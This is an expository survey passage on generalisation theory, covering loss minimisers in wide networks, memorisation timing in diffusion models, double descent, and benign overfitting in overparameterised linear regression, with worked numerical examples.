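Among wide networks with one hidden layer, the weight limit and the cross-entropy loss together rule out minimisers that generalise badly. Suppose a network of width W₀ = 10 classifies every input correctly with an output of size at least c = 1, and training uses a network of width W = 1,000. The wide network has room for about 100 copies of the small one. Their combined output has the correct sign and a size of about 100, so the cross-entropy on every example is about 10⁻⁴³. An interpolator whose outputs all have size 1 has a loss of 0.31, so it is not a minimiser. Every minimiser must have large outputs on the training examples, close to the maximum the weight limit allows. Yu and colleagues then use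 a Rademacher bound, which tightens as n grows, to show that a minimiser's outputs also have the correct sign on most new inputs.

Each assumption is needed for this argument:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Weights between −1 and 1 | Scaling up any network that classifies the sample correctly, even a bad one, brings the cross-entropy as close to zero as desired |
| Cross-entropy loss | With squared loss, some minimisers can be no better than a coin flip |
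| Separated classes without noise | No network classifies every input correctly, so the bound does not apply |

The middle row gives a theorem by Yu and colleagues for the same networks and weight limit. It covers squared loss and every other loss that reaches its minimum at a finite output. For some distribution with separated, noise-free classes, and for any sample size, a wide enough network has, with probability 0.99, a minimiser whose accuracy is at most 0.5. All networks that fit the training labels exactly have zero squared loss, so minimising it does not favour one over another. The conflict can therefore remain without label noise, and Mücke and Steinwart's theorem also holds for noise-free labels.

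Exact minimisation is hard to achieve. Yu and colleagues extend their bound to networks whose loss is at most q times the minimum, but its main term is then qW₀/(cW). In the example, stopping training at an average loss of 10⁻⁶ gives a q of more than 10³⁷, which makes the bound vacuous.

Another of their results shows that whether the minimisers agree can depend on the architecture. The inputs are 10,000 equally spaced, equally likely points on a line, labelled +1 and −1 in turn. If the network's units compute sin(πz), 22 examples are enough, with probability 0.95, for every minimiser to classify all the inputs correctly. With ReLU units, which compute max(z, 0), some minimiser on the same 22 examples has an accuracy below 0.51, whatever the network's width. The sine units help because they match the alternating pattern, but someone choosing the architecture would have to know that pattern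 in advance.

### Diffusion models, where the exact minimiser is unwanted

For diffusion models, which many image generators use, ERM does pick out one model, but it is the wrong one. During training, the model receives an example with random noise added and learns to predict the original. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps.

For squared loss, the best prediction for a noisy input x is the average of all originals that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. If the only possible originals are the training examples x₁, …, xₙ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, this average is

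m(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ·exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)).

*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) explains that this function is the unique global minimiser of the empirical loss. Suppose the training examples are the numbers 0 and 1, and the noisy input is 0.4. With σ = 1, the prediction is 0.475, a mixture of both examples. With σ = 0.1, it is 0.00005, almost exactly the nearer example, 0. Generation therefore ends at a training example as the noise goes to zero.

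Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out two differences between diffusion models and supervised learning. A diffusion model's training loss cannot reach zero, because no model can predict random noise perfectly. A classifier can memorise its training set and still classify new inputs well, whereas a generator that has fully memorised its training set produces only copies.

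Real diffusion models do generate new images, so they must stop short of the minimiser. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when models start to copy their training images. They trained networks with 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared only after about 300n steps for n training images, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and almost 10 million for 32,768. Between these two times, the model generates good images that are not copies.

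Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in much larger models. They trained networks with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. After 262,144 steps, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1 per cent for the largest training set to 100 per cent for the smaller ones. For the largest set, stopping when the validation loss began to diverge from the training loss gave no copies and the best image quality of the run. The onset of copying was also proportional to the size of the training set for a diffusion model trained on text.

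Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from the same random noise. Early in training, the two models produced nearly identical images, so what each had learned depended little on which set it was trained on. Later in training, each model's images grew more similar to its own training set.

The likely explanation is that the minimiser differs from the ideal denoiser mainly through sharp features around individual training points, which networks learn slowly. Favero and colleagues show that, for kernel methods, the time needed to learn these features grows at least in proportion to n. Kaiser and Kollmann report in *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) that overfitting first appears as a gap between training and validation loss at intermediate noise levels, and that the model's remaining errors prevent it from recalling training points exactly.

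Marion and Wu varied several settings on CIFAR-10 and confirmed that the number of training steps before copying starts is proportional to the number of images. Larger models started copying sooner but produced better images before that point. For batches of 16 to 128 images, the number of steps before copying was inversely proportional to the batch size. This relationship cannot hold up to batches of the whole training set, because the number of steps would then not depend on the number of images, and Bonnaire and colleagues found that it still does.

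Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large diffusion models avoid memorisation because training ends too early for it to occur. With n training images, the 300n rule would give 300 billion steps for a billion images. But these experiments used at most 32,768 images, and the rule concerns the typical image. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which the large image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced a non-negligible share of their training data.

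### What a held-out set can decide

Mücke and Steinwart conclude that, for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the only way to tell good interpolators from bad ones is to use a validation set of data held out from training. In the example with ten points, the two interpolators have risks of 0.103 and 0.888. By Hoeffding's inequality, 20 validation examples are enough to rank them correctly with probability 0.99.

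Choosing among more candidates requires only a little more data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rates of K candidates on m validation examples are all within √(ln(2K/δ)/(2m)) of their risks. For 100 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.02, so the candidate with the lowest validation error has a risk within about 0.04 of the best candidate's.

But validation can only select from the candidates that training has produced. For their construction, Mücke and Steinwart can list a finite set of cube widths that is certain to include a good one, so validation finds an interpolator that converges at the best possible rate. Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent have no such guarantee, so all the candidates could be poor.

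Stopping at the lowest validation loss can also select a different model from stopping at the lowest validation error. As logistic regression continues on separable data, the weights grow, and so does the loss on any misclassified validation example. An example on the wrong side of the boundary by 0.1 has a loss of 1.3 when the weights have length 10 and a loss of 10 when they have length 100, but it counts as one error in both cases. Soudry and colleagues show that the validation loss can therefore rise while further training is still beneficial.

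For diffusion models, validation loss detects the onset of copying, but Marion and Wu note that it is a poor measure of how good the images look. The usual measures of image quality compare the distribution of generated images with that of real ones. In their experiments, these measures gave nearly the same result against the training images as against the test images throughout, even as the model went from producing new images to producing copies. Detecting copies requires comparing each generated image with the training set.

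## Test error as a model grows past the point of exact fit

In many experiments, the error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the sample exactly, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. The first fall and the rise follow the classical trade-off between approximation and estimation error. The second fall occurs among models that all have zero training error, so it must come from differences between exact fits.

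### Why the error peaks at the threshold

A calculation with two training examples shows the mechanism. Suppose the labels follow a linear function, except that noise adds 0.1 to the first label and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Least-squares weights are a linear function of the labels, so the noise changes them by the same amount whatever the true function is:

| Number of features | First input | Second input | Change in the weights caused by noise |
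|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1) | (1) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1.1) | (2.1, −2) |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1.1, −1) | about (0, 0, 0.1) |

With one feature, the model cannot fit both noisy labels, so it averages them and the noise cancels. With two features, exactly one weight vector fits both labels. The inputs differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, so fitting a difference of 0.2 in the noise changes the second weight by −2. The prediction for a new input (1, 0) then changes by 2.1, which is 21 times the noise in either label. The third feature clearly separates the two examples, so the minimum-norm interpolator can fit the noise with a weight of only 0.1 on that feature.

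In general, this effect depends on the singular values of the feature matrix X, which measure how strongly X stretches weight vectors in different directions. Fitting noise along a direction with singular value s multiplies the noise by 1/s. With two features, the singular values are 2.05 and 0.049, and the noise lies almost entirely along the direction with the smaller value, so it grows by a factor of about 20. With three features, the smaller singular value is 1.41.

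Random features behave the same way. For 100 examples with independent standard Gaussian features, the smallest singular value of the feature matrix is about 3 with 50 features, typically around 0.1 with 100, and about 4 with 200.

Past the threshold, adding features cannot increase the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator, because the old solution still fits if the new features get zero weight. Belkin and colleagues fitted 10 points with one-dimensional inputs, using ReLU units with random incoming weights. The norm of the output weights, scaled by the square root of the number of units, was about 695 with 40 units and 159 with 4,000. The larger model's curve was also visibly smoother. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) describes a similar case, in which a polynomial of degree 1,000 fitted by gradient descent passes through every training point and still follows the true curve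 closely.

### The excess risk for uncorrelated features

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the whole curve for linear regression. The p features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a linear function of them plus noise of variance σ², and the true weight vector has squared length r². As the number of examples n and the number of features p grow with a fixed ratio γ = p/n, the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution approaches

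σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Below the threshold, this solution is ordinary least squares, which has no bias, so the excess risk is all variance. Above the threshold, the first term is squared bias and the second is variance.

The bias arises because the fitted weights are a combination of the n training inputs, so on average they capture only a fraction n/p = 1/γ of the true vector's squared length.

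The variance is σ² times the sum of 1/s² over the nonzero singular values. Above the threshold, there are always n of these, and they grow as features are added, so the variance falls. For r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the values are:

| γ | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk | Squared length of fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 10 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
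| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

Always predicting zero has an excess risk of 4. The fitted model does worse when γ is between 0.8 and 1.33, and its limiting excess risk is infinite at γ = 1.

In this example, the lowest excess risk among overparameterised models is 3, at γ = 2, and every model with γ below 0.75 has a lower one. Beyond γ = 2, the fitted weights keep shrinking but the excess risk rises, because the minimum-norm rule shrinks the signal along with the noise. If r² is at most σ², no interpolator in this setting has lower excess risk than predicting zero.

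The true function always uses exactly the p features in the model, so the table does not show a growing model on a single problem. It's easier to read with p fixed and n changing. With 100 features, γ = 2 means 50 examples, γ = 1.1 means about 91, and γ = 0.5 means 200. Going from 50 to 91 examples raises the excess risk from 3 to 10.4, and going to 200 lowers it to 1.

### When new features carry signal

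In practice, people usually add features because the existing ones miss part of the true function. Hastie and colleagues model this by letting the observed features account for a growing share of the signal. In one version, the missing share is 1/(1 + γ)². With r² = 4 and σ² = 1 as before, their formula gives these minima on the two sides of the threshold:

| | Approximation error | Estimation error | Excess risk |
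|---|---|---|---|
| Best model below the threshold (γ ≈ 0.2) | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Best model above the threshold (γ ≈ 3) | 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Now the best interpolator beats the best smaller model. Its estimation error is more than three times as large, but the reduction in approximation error outweighs this increase. Once the features capture most of the signal, adding more features raises the excess risk again, as in the first table.

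In another model studied by Hastie and colleagues, the excess risk falls steadily past the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features per example. The label in this model depends on a small number of hidden variables, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. Each new feature therefore adds information about the same few variables, and the measurement noise averages out over many features. They point out that this resembles the behaviour of neural networks. However, the features in their model are fixed before training, whereas networks learn theirs, and they note that this could change the results significantly.

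### Experiments on images and text

Belkin and colleagues tested the pattern on standard datasets without adding label noise. In the clearest experiment, they computed random wave-like features of 10,000 MNIST digits and fitted the labels by least squares. An exact fit first became possible at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Past this threshold, they used the minimum-norm solution, and accuracy improved with more features until it exceeded that of the best model below the threshold. A kernel method, the limit of infinitely many features, was more accurate still. The test error curve had the same shape on photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts.

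They also trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of digits. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters (some 50 hidden units), or one parameter for each combination of example and class. Networks below this size started from the trained weights of a smaller network, and larger ones started from random weights, so the training procedure changed at the same size where the error peaked. But the peak was still visible, with more scatter, when every network started from random weights.

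By the same count, Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might require about a billion parameters. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the threshold is probably much lower, because the correct class only needs the highest score, not an exact value. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained has fewer than 30 million parameters, yet it fit 95 per cent of random ImageNet labels.

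In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested larger networks, varying the width of five-layer convolutional networks and of ResNet18, a residual network with 18 layers. They trained most of them for up to 4,000 passes over the data. The size of the peak in test error depended strongly on label noise. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the error only levelled off near the threshold when the labels were clean, but peaked when some were wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, both architectures had a peak even with clean labels. Data augmentation, label noise and additional examples all make the training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger models.

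Nakkiran and colleagues also trained transformers to translate between languages, using up to 200,000 sentence pairs, and found a peak in the test loss. For some model sizes, training on 18,000 sentences gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000, much as in the linear example with 50 and 91 examples.

Training time can have the same effect as size. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. More training raises this number, so a large network can pass the point of exact fit during a single run. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of labels wrong, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose and fell again during training. Medium-sized networks only just reached an exact fit, and their test error fell and then rose, so stopping early gave a lower error.

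The hypothesis that error peaks where effective complexity equals the sample size is deliberately informal. It does not predict the peak's width or height, and its 10 per cent cut-off for "almost zero" training error is a rule of thumb. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that networks at this threshold have effectively only one way to fit the data, which makes them sensitive to noise, as in the linear case. In support, they found that averaging the predictions of several networks helped most near the threshold.

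Double descent was observed long before it was named. Physicists may have been the first to show it, for minimum-norm linear regression, in a 1989 paper listed in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020). Belkin and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked it because they usually regularised flexible models and stopped training neural networks early. Classical statisticians also often measured error on fresh labels at the training inputs. All interpolators do equally badly on that measure, so it cannot show a second descent.

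Later experiments have mostly confirmed the pattern in convolutional and residual networks. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a peak in test error on CIFAR-100 without added noise. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports a peak on CIFAR-10 for five-layer convolutional networks, also without added noise. The peak grew and moved to larger models when 10 or 20 per cent of the labels were wrong. *DSD²* (2023) reports that a similar curve can appear as more and more weights are removed from a large trained network.

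This evidence has little bearing on today's large language models. They stay far below the threshold during pretraining on trillions of tokens, so the explanation above predicts no peak at that stage. A peak could matter when a model makes many training passes over a small dataset.

### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that some of the best-known double descent plots combine two different ways of adding parameters. The simplest case is an experiment by Belkin and colleagues with decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and make one prediction per leaf. In the first part of the curve, a single tree gets more leaves. Once it cannot grow any further, Belkin and colleagues add more trees and average the predictions of all the trees.

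Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With a fixed number of trees, adding leaves made the test error either follow the classical U-shape or fall steadily and then level off. With a fixed number of leaves, adding trees only lowered the error. The peak appeared where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and they could move or remove it by switching earlier.

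In linear regression, the switch is harder to see because only the number of features changes. Curth and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm interpolator with p > n features is the same as ordinary least squares on n combinations of those features, chosen without using the labels. Past the threshold, the number of fitted coefficients stays at n, and further features only change the combinations. Curth and colleagues moved the peak away from p = n by fitting fewer than n combinations before adding further features, and they produced several peaks by alternating between adding combinations and adding features. A second descent also occurred in models that never fit their training data exactly.

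Curth and colleagues then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. In all these methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ. The effective number is n times the average of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)² over a set of inputs. A k-nearest-neighbour average gives weight 1/k to each of k labels, so its effective number is n/k. With 100 examples, that is 100 for the nearest-neighbour rule and 10 for an average of ten neighbours. At the training inputs, the effective number is n for every interpolator, as are the classical degrees of freedom, but at new inputs it can differ between interpolators. When they plotted test error against the effective number at new inputs, the double-descent curves became U-shaped.

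In the model with uncorrelated features, the effective number at new inputs is n times the variance, divided by σ². With 100 examples, it is 100, 900, 1,000, 100 and 11 for the five rows of the first γ table. It falls past the threshold because the variance falls. The effective number describes a model's sensitivity to noise better than the parameter count does, but it does not determine the risk, because it leaves out the bias. For example, it is 100 at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 2, but the excess risks are 1 and 3.

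Curth and colleagues limit their argument to trees, boosting (which adds small trees one after another) and linear regression, and leave open whether it applies to deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues changed only the width in each comparison of network size, so there is no obvious switch like the one from adding leaves to adding trees.

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the effective number of parameters to neural networks by adding up linear approximations of the training steps. They trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, and the effective number at test inputs fell as the networks grew past the point of exact fit. This suggests that a similar drop in sensitivity to noise occurs in small networks, but does not identify a second way of adding parameters. The method requires gradients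 for every training and test example at every step, which is probably too much computation for very large models.

Another measure, effective dimensionality, counts the directions in weight space that the training data determine well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows that it rises up to the threshold and then falls, both for ResNet18 and for a linear model. But Curth and colleagues argue that it does not fall past the threshold in linear regression. The disagreement may come from how each calculation scales the features.

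### Removing the peak with regularisation

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the average squared error. This changes the factor that multiplies noise along a direction with singular value s from 1/s to s/(s² + nλ). In the two-feature example, a penalty with nλ = 0.1 reduces the factor for the small singular value from about 20 to 0.48, and the factor for the large one only from 0.49 to 0.48. The penalty thus suppresses the directions that cause the peak and barely changes the well-determined ones.

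For uncorrelated features, Hastie and colleagues show that the best penalty is λ = σ²γ/r². With r² = 4 and σ² = 1, it gives these excess risks:

| γ | Minimum-norm solution | Ridge with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 10.4 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.69 |

The peak is gone, and the excess risk rises smoothly with γ. This does not require knowing r² or σ². Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the model on each example after fitting it to all the others, leads to the same limiting risk. But ridge regression with a positive penalty removes the peak by giving up the exact fit.

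Tuning the penalty can also change which model size is best. In the earlier case where the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + γ)², the best interpolator has about three features per example and an excess risk of 3.4. With the best penalty, the lowest excess risk is about 2.6 and occurs near γ = 1, where the unregularised solution performs worst.

Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a ridge penalty, because it leaves the directions with small singular values mostly unfitted. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* accordingly describes the peak as appearing without early stopping or regularisation. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that early stopping reduces the peak, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that one should no longer expect it under usual training practice. A practitioner who tunes on held-out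 data may therefore never see a peak, even if the same networks would show one if trained to an exact fit.

Regularisation does not always improve on interpolation. In the model with hidden variables, the best penalty approaches zero when features far outnumber examples, even if the labels are noisy. Hastie and colleagues explain that measurement noise in the features already acts like a ridge penalty, so the minimum-norm interpolator needs no additional penalty.

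## When fitting noise costs almost nothing in linear regression

When all features have the same variance, the minimum-norm interpolator cannot have both low bias and low variance. With ten times as many features as training examples, the earlier formula gave a variance of only 0.1σ², but the model missed nine tenths of the signal. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) showed that both errors can go to zero if the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and very slightly in many others. The model then learns the signal from the strong directions and fits the noise mostly with the weak ones.

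The inputs x have mean zero and more features than there are training examples, possibly infinitely many. Their covariance matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the data distribution. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the components of x are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances of x along those directions. The label is a linear function of x with weight vector θ, plus noise of variance σ². The theorem also assumes that the components of x along these directions are independent, and that the components and the noise are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

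### Two effective ranks

Leave out the k largest eigenvalues. Two numbers describe the rest, which form the tail:

r_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)/λₖ₊₁

R_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)²/(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

Both effective ranks equal the number of directions in the tail when all its eigenvalues are equal, and can be much smaller when the eigenvalues are very unequal. For example, a tail with one eigenvalue of 1 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.01 has 100 directions, but r_k is about 2.0 and R_k about 3.9. In general, R_k lies between r_k and r_k².

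The index k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. It separates the strong directions, which the model learns, from the weak ones, which it uses to fit noise.

If k* is at least a certain fraction of n, or if no such k exists, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise, the variance (the part of the excess risk that comes from label noise) is of order

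σ²(k*/n + n/R), where R is the value of R_k at k = k*.

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n examples. The second is the error from noise in the weak directions. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) explains that a large effective rank spreads this error evenly over many directions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, so a better analysis could improve only the constants.

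Their bound on the bias is of order ‖θ‖²·λ₁·√(r₀/n) when r₀ is at most n. For inputs scaled so that λ₁ = 1, and weights θ of bounded length, interpolation is therefore benign if three ratios go to zero as the sample grows:

- r₀/n: the total variance of the inputs is small compared with the sample size.
- k*/n: there are few strong directions compared with examples.
- n/R: the effective number of weak directions is much larger than the sample size.

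The second and third conditions are also necessary. The first is necessary up to a logarithmic factor if the guarantee has to hold for every θ of a given length.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 50 strong directions with eigenvalue 1, and a million weak ones with eigenvalue 0.00001. The weak eigenvalues add up to 10. We set b = 2 and ignore the other constants.

For k below 50, r_k is at most 60, far less than the required 2,000. At k = 50, it jumps to 10/0.00001 = 1,000,000, so k* = 50. The other effective rank is R = 10²/(1,000,000 × 0.00001²) = 1,000,000. The variance is then about

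σ²(50/1,000 + 1,000/1,000,000) = 0.051σ².

Least squares on the 50 strong features alone would already cost about 0.05σ². Fitting all the noise exactly adds only about 0.001σ².

### Interpolation as hidden ridge regression

The weak directions also affect how the model fits the strong ones. Let S be the part of the feature matrix X that belongs to the strong directions and W the part that belongs to the weak ones. The minimum-norm interpolator has weights Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and XXᵀ = SSᵀ + WWᵀ.

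The entries of WWᵀ are inner products between the weak parts of the training inputs. In the example, each weak part has a squared length of about 10, the sum of a million small terms. The inner product of two different weak parts is typically only about 0.01 in size, because positive and negative terms almost cancel. So WWᵀ is close to 10 times the identity matrix I, and the weights on the strong directions are approximately

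Sᵀ(SSᵀ + 10I)⁻¹y.

This is ridge regression on the strong features, with a penalty of 10‖w‖² added to the sum of squared errors. With 1,000 examples, the penalty multiplies the coefficient of a direction with eigenvalue 1 by about 1,000/(1,000 + 10), shrinking it by about 1 per cent. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin's survey *Deep learning* calls this effect self-induced regularisation. Unlike the implicit bias of gradient descent, it depends on the data distribution as well as on the algorithm.

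Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, use the hidden penalty to obtain a sharper bound on the bias. Up to constants, it is the sum of two terms:

- the whole variance of the signal that lies in the weak directions, because the model does not learn that part;
- (T/n)² times the sum of θᵢ²/λᵢ over the strong directions, where T is the sum of the weak eigenvalues.

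In the example, the second term is 0.0001‖θ‖², whereas the general bound √(r₀/n) gives about 0.24‖θ‖². But if a tenth of the signal's variance lies in the weak directions, almost all of that tenth remains as error. So benign interpolation depends on the true function as well as the inputs.

Changing the weak directions affects the two kinds of error differently. With 50 strong directions and 1,000 examples as before:

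| Weak directions | Hidden penalty | Variance bound, ignoring constants | Shrinkage of strong coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 with eigenvalue 0.00001 | 10 | 0.051σ² | 1% |
| 10,000 with eigenvalue 0.001 | 10 | 0.15σ² | 1% |
| 1,000,000 with eigenvalue 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.051σ² | 50% |

In the second row, the noise has fewer directions to spread over. In the third, the weak directions together are strong enough that the penalty removes half of the signal. With only 1,000 weak directions of eigenvalue 0.01, the penalty picture no longer applies because r_k never reaches 2,000, and fitting the noise adds at least a constant times σ² to the error.

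Too strong a penalty does harm even without label noise. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, work through an idealised case with one direction of variance 100, 50,000 directions of variance 1 and 500 examples. The hidden penalty is 50,000, which equals the number of examples times the variance of the first direction (500 × 100), so interpolation halves the one useful coefficient. The test error is 0.2525 times that of always predicting zero, and the halved coefficient accounts for 0.25 of that 0.2525.

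Tsigler and Bartlett show that adding a positive ridge penalty smaller than the hidden penalty does not change the order of their bounds. A negative penalty can help when noise is low, because it cancels part of the hidden one. In the worked example, a penalty of −5 would leave an effective penalty of 5 and halve the shrinkage. The error that noise adds through the weak directions would rise from about 0.001σ² to 0.004σ². The model would no longer interpolate, because its predictions would overshoot the training labels.

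### A smooth part and a spiky part

The fitted function is the sum of a part that uses the strong directions and a part that uses the weak ones. The strong part predicts most of the signal. At each training input, the weak part supplies whatever is missing from the label, which is mostly the noise ξᵢ. It is approximately a sum of n functions, one for each training example:

(ξᵢ/10)·⟨weak part of xᵢ, weak part of x⟩.

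At x = xᵢ, the inner product is about 10, so the function equals ξᵢ. At a new input, the inner product is typically about 0.01 in size, so the function is about 0.001ξᵢ. The 1,000 such contributions have random signs, so their sum has a standard deviation of about √1,000 × 0.001σ, or 0.03σ. Its square, 0.001σ², is the n/R term in the variance bound.

Each of these functions is like a spike, large at one training input and almost zero at a typical new one, because the new input's weak part is almost perpendicular to the weak part of every training input. The functions are still linear and need no sharp corners, since in high dimensions a new input is usually far from even the nearest training input.

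In low dimensions, the spikes have to be narrow. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin describe a local average that weights an example at distance u by u⁻ᵃ if u is below a bandwidth h, and by zero otherwise. The weight goes to infinity as u goes to zero, so the average fits every label exactly. The bandwidth alone determines how much it smooths between the training points.

With inputs on a line, a = 0.4 and about 100 examples within the bandwidth, one example outweighs all the others combined only if the new input is within about 0.000003h of it. These intervals cover about 0.03 per cent of the line, so the prediction at nearly every new input averages many labels. For functions that satisfy a standard smoothness condition, a suitable bandwidth gives the best possible rate of convergence in any fixed dimension d, provided a is below d/2. Mücke and Steinwart's construction similarly separates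 prediction from fitting by using tiny boxes around the training points.

*Mind the spikes* (2023) applies the idea to kernels and neural networks in fixed dimension. It adds a spiky component to a smooth kernel or activation function, so the fitted function splits into a smooth part that captures the signal and a spiky part that fits the noise. The construction relies on the infinite-width limit, and the paper leaves open whether useful spikes exist for deep, narrow networks. Ordinary smooth kernels in fixed dimension can lack such spikes and may then predict badly after an exact fit.

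### Which inputs have a suitable tail

Having infinitely many features does not guarantee that fitting the noise adds little error. If each eigenvalue is half the previous one, then r_k = 2 for every k, so no k* exists and fitting the noise always adds at least a constant times σ² to the error.

Slower decay helps, but only within a narrow range. If the k-th eigenvalue is k⁻ᵅ with α above 1, r_k is about k/(α − 1). For α = 2, k* is about bn, which is too large for the bound to apply. For α = 1.01, k* is about bn/100, so k*/n stays near b/100 as n grows instead of going to zero. For α = 1, the eigenvalues have an infinite sum, so the theorem does not apply. Bartlett, Long and colleagues show that with eigenvalues k⁻ᵅ·(ln(k + 1))⁻ᵝ and a fixed distribution, interpolation is benign only if α = 1 and β is above 1. Even then, with β = 2, the variance falls only about as fast as 1/ln n.

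Interpolation can be benign for a much wider range of eigenvalue sequences when the number of dimensions is finite but grows with the sample. For example, p eigenvalues might fall exponentially, with a small amount ε added to each, as independent measurement noise in every feature would do. Interpolation is then benign if p grows faster than n and the total added variance, εp, is small compared with n but not exponentially small. If εp is too small, many of the original eigenvalues are still large compared with the tail, and k* is too large. Bartlett, Long and colleagues consider the finite-dimensional case more typical of benign interpolation.

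### When the true function is not linear

*The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) shows that the result depends strongly on the assumption that the average label is a linear function of the input. When this assumption fails, even the best linear model has some error that is not noise, and the minimum-norm interpolator generally does not converge to that model.

This happens because the hidden penalty can differ between examples. If the weak part of xᵢ is short, fitting the i-th label with the weak directions requires large weights, so the minimum-norm solution relies more on the strong directions for that example. In the limit of infinitely many weak directions, the strong weights solve a least-squares problem in which each example counts in proportion to 1/‖weak part of xᵢ‖². The unequal weighting makes no difference if the true function is linear, because the same weights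 are best under any weighting. It also makes no difference if all the weak parts have the same length and are unrelated to the rest of the data.

Shamir's counterexample has one strong feature x₁, uniform between −a and a, and the label is exp(x₁). The weak part of the input has random direction and a squared length close to exp(x₁). For a = 1, the best linear predictor gives x₁ a weight of about 1.10. The interpolator's weight on x₁ converges to 0, because dividing the label exp(x₁) by the squared length leaves a constant, which is uncorrelated with x₁. The estimation error stays near 0.41 however large the sample, although the weak directions are as numerous and as evenly spread as the theorem by Bartlett, Long and colleagues requires.

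Changing the loss can also make interpolation harmful. An exact fit minimises both the squared error and the absolute error on the training data, so the minimum-norm solution is the same for both. But the best prediction on new data is the mean label for squared error and the median for absolute error. Suppose labels are 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, whatever the input. An interpolator that predicts the mean, 3, at new inputs is optimal for squared error. Its expected absolute error is 4.2, whereas always predicting the median, 0, gives an error of 3. Shamir concludes that benign interpolation in one problem can rule it out in another.

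Shamir's proofs require more dimensions than the original theorem. With Gaussian weak features, the dimension has to grow faster than the cube of the sample size, which means well over a billion dimensions for 1,000 examples.

### Classification

The results for classification are more favourable, because a classifier only needs to get the sign right. Shamir proves that, in the same setting with a fixed number of strong features, the strong weights v of the maximum-margin solution approach the minimum of

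E[max(0, 1 − y⟨x, v⟩)²/‖weak part of x‖²],

where x inside the inner product stands for the strong features only. Interpolation is benign if the classifier that minimises this weighted loss also has close to the lowest possible error rate.

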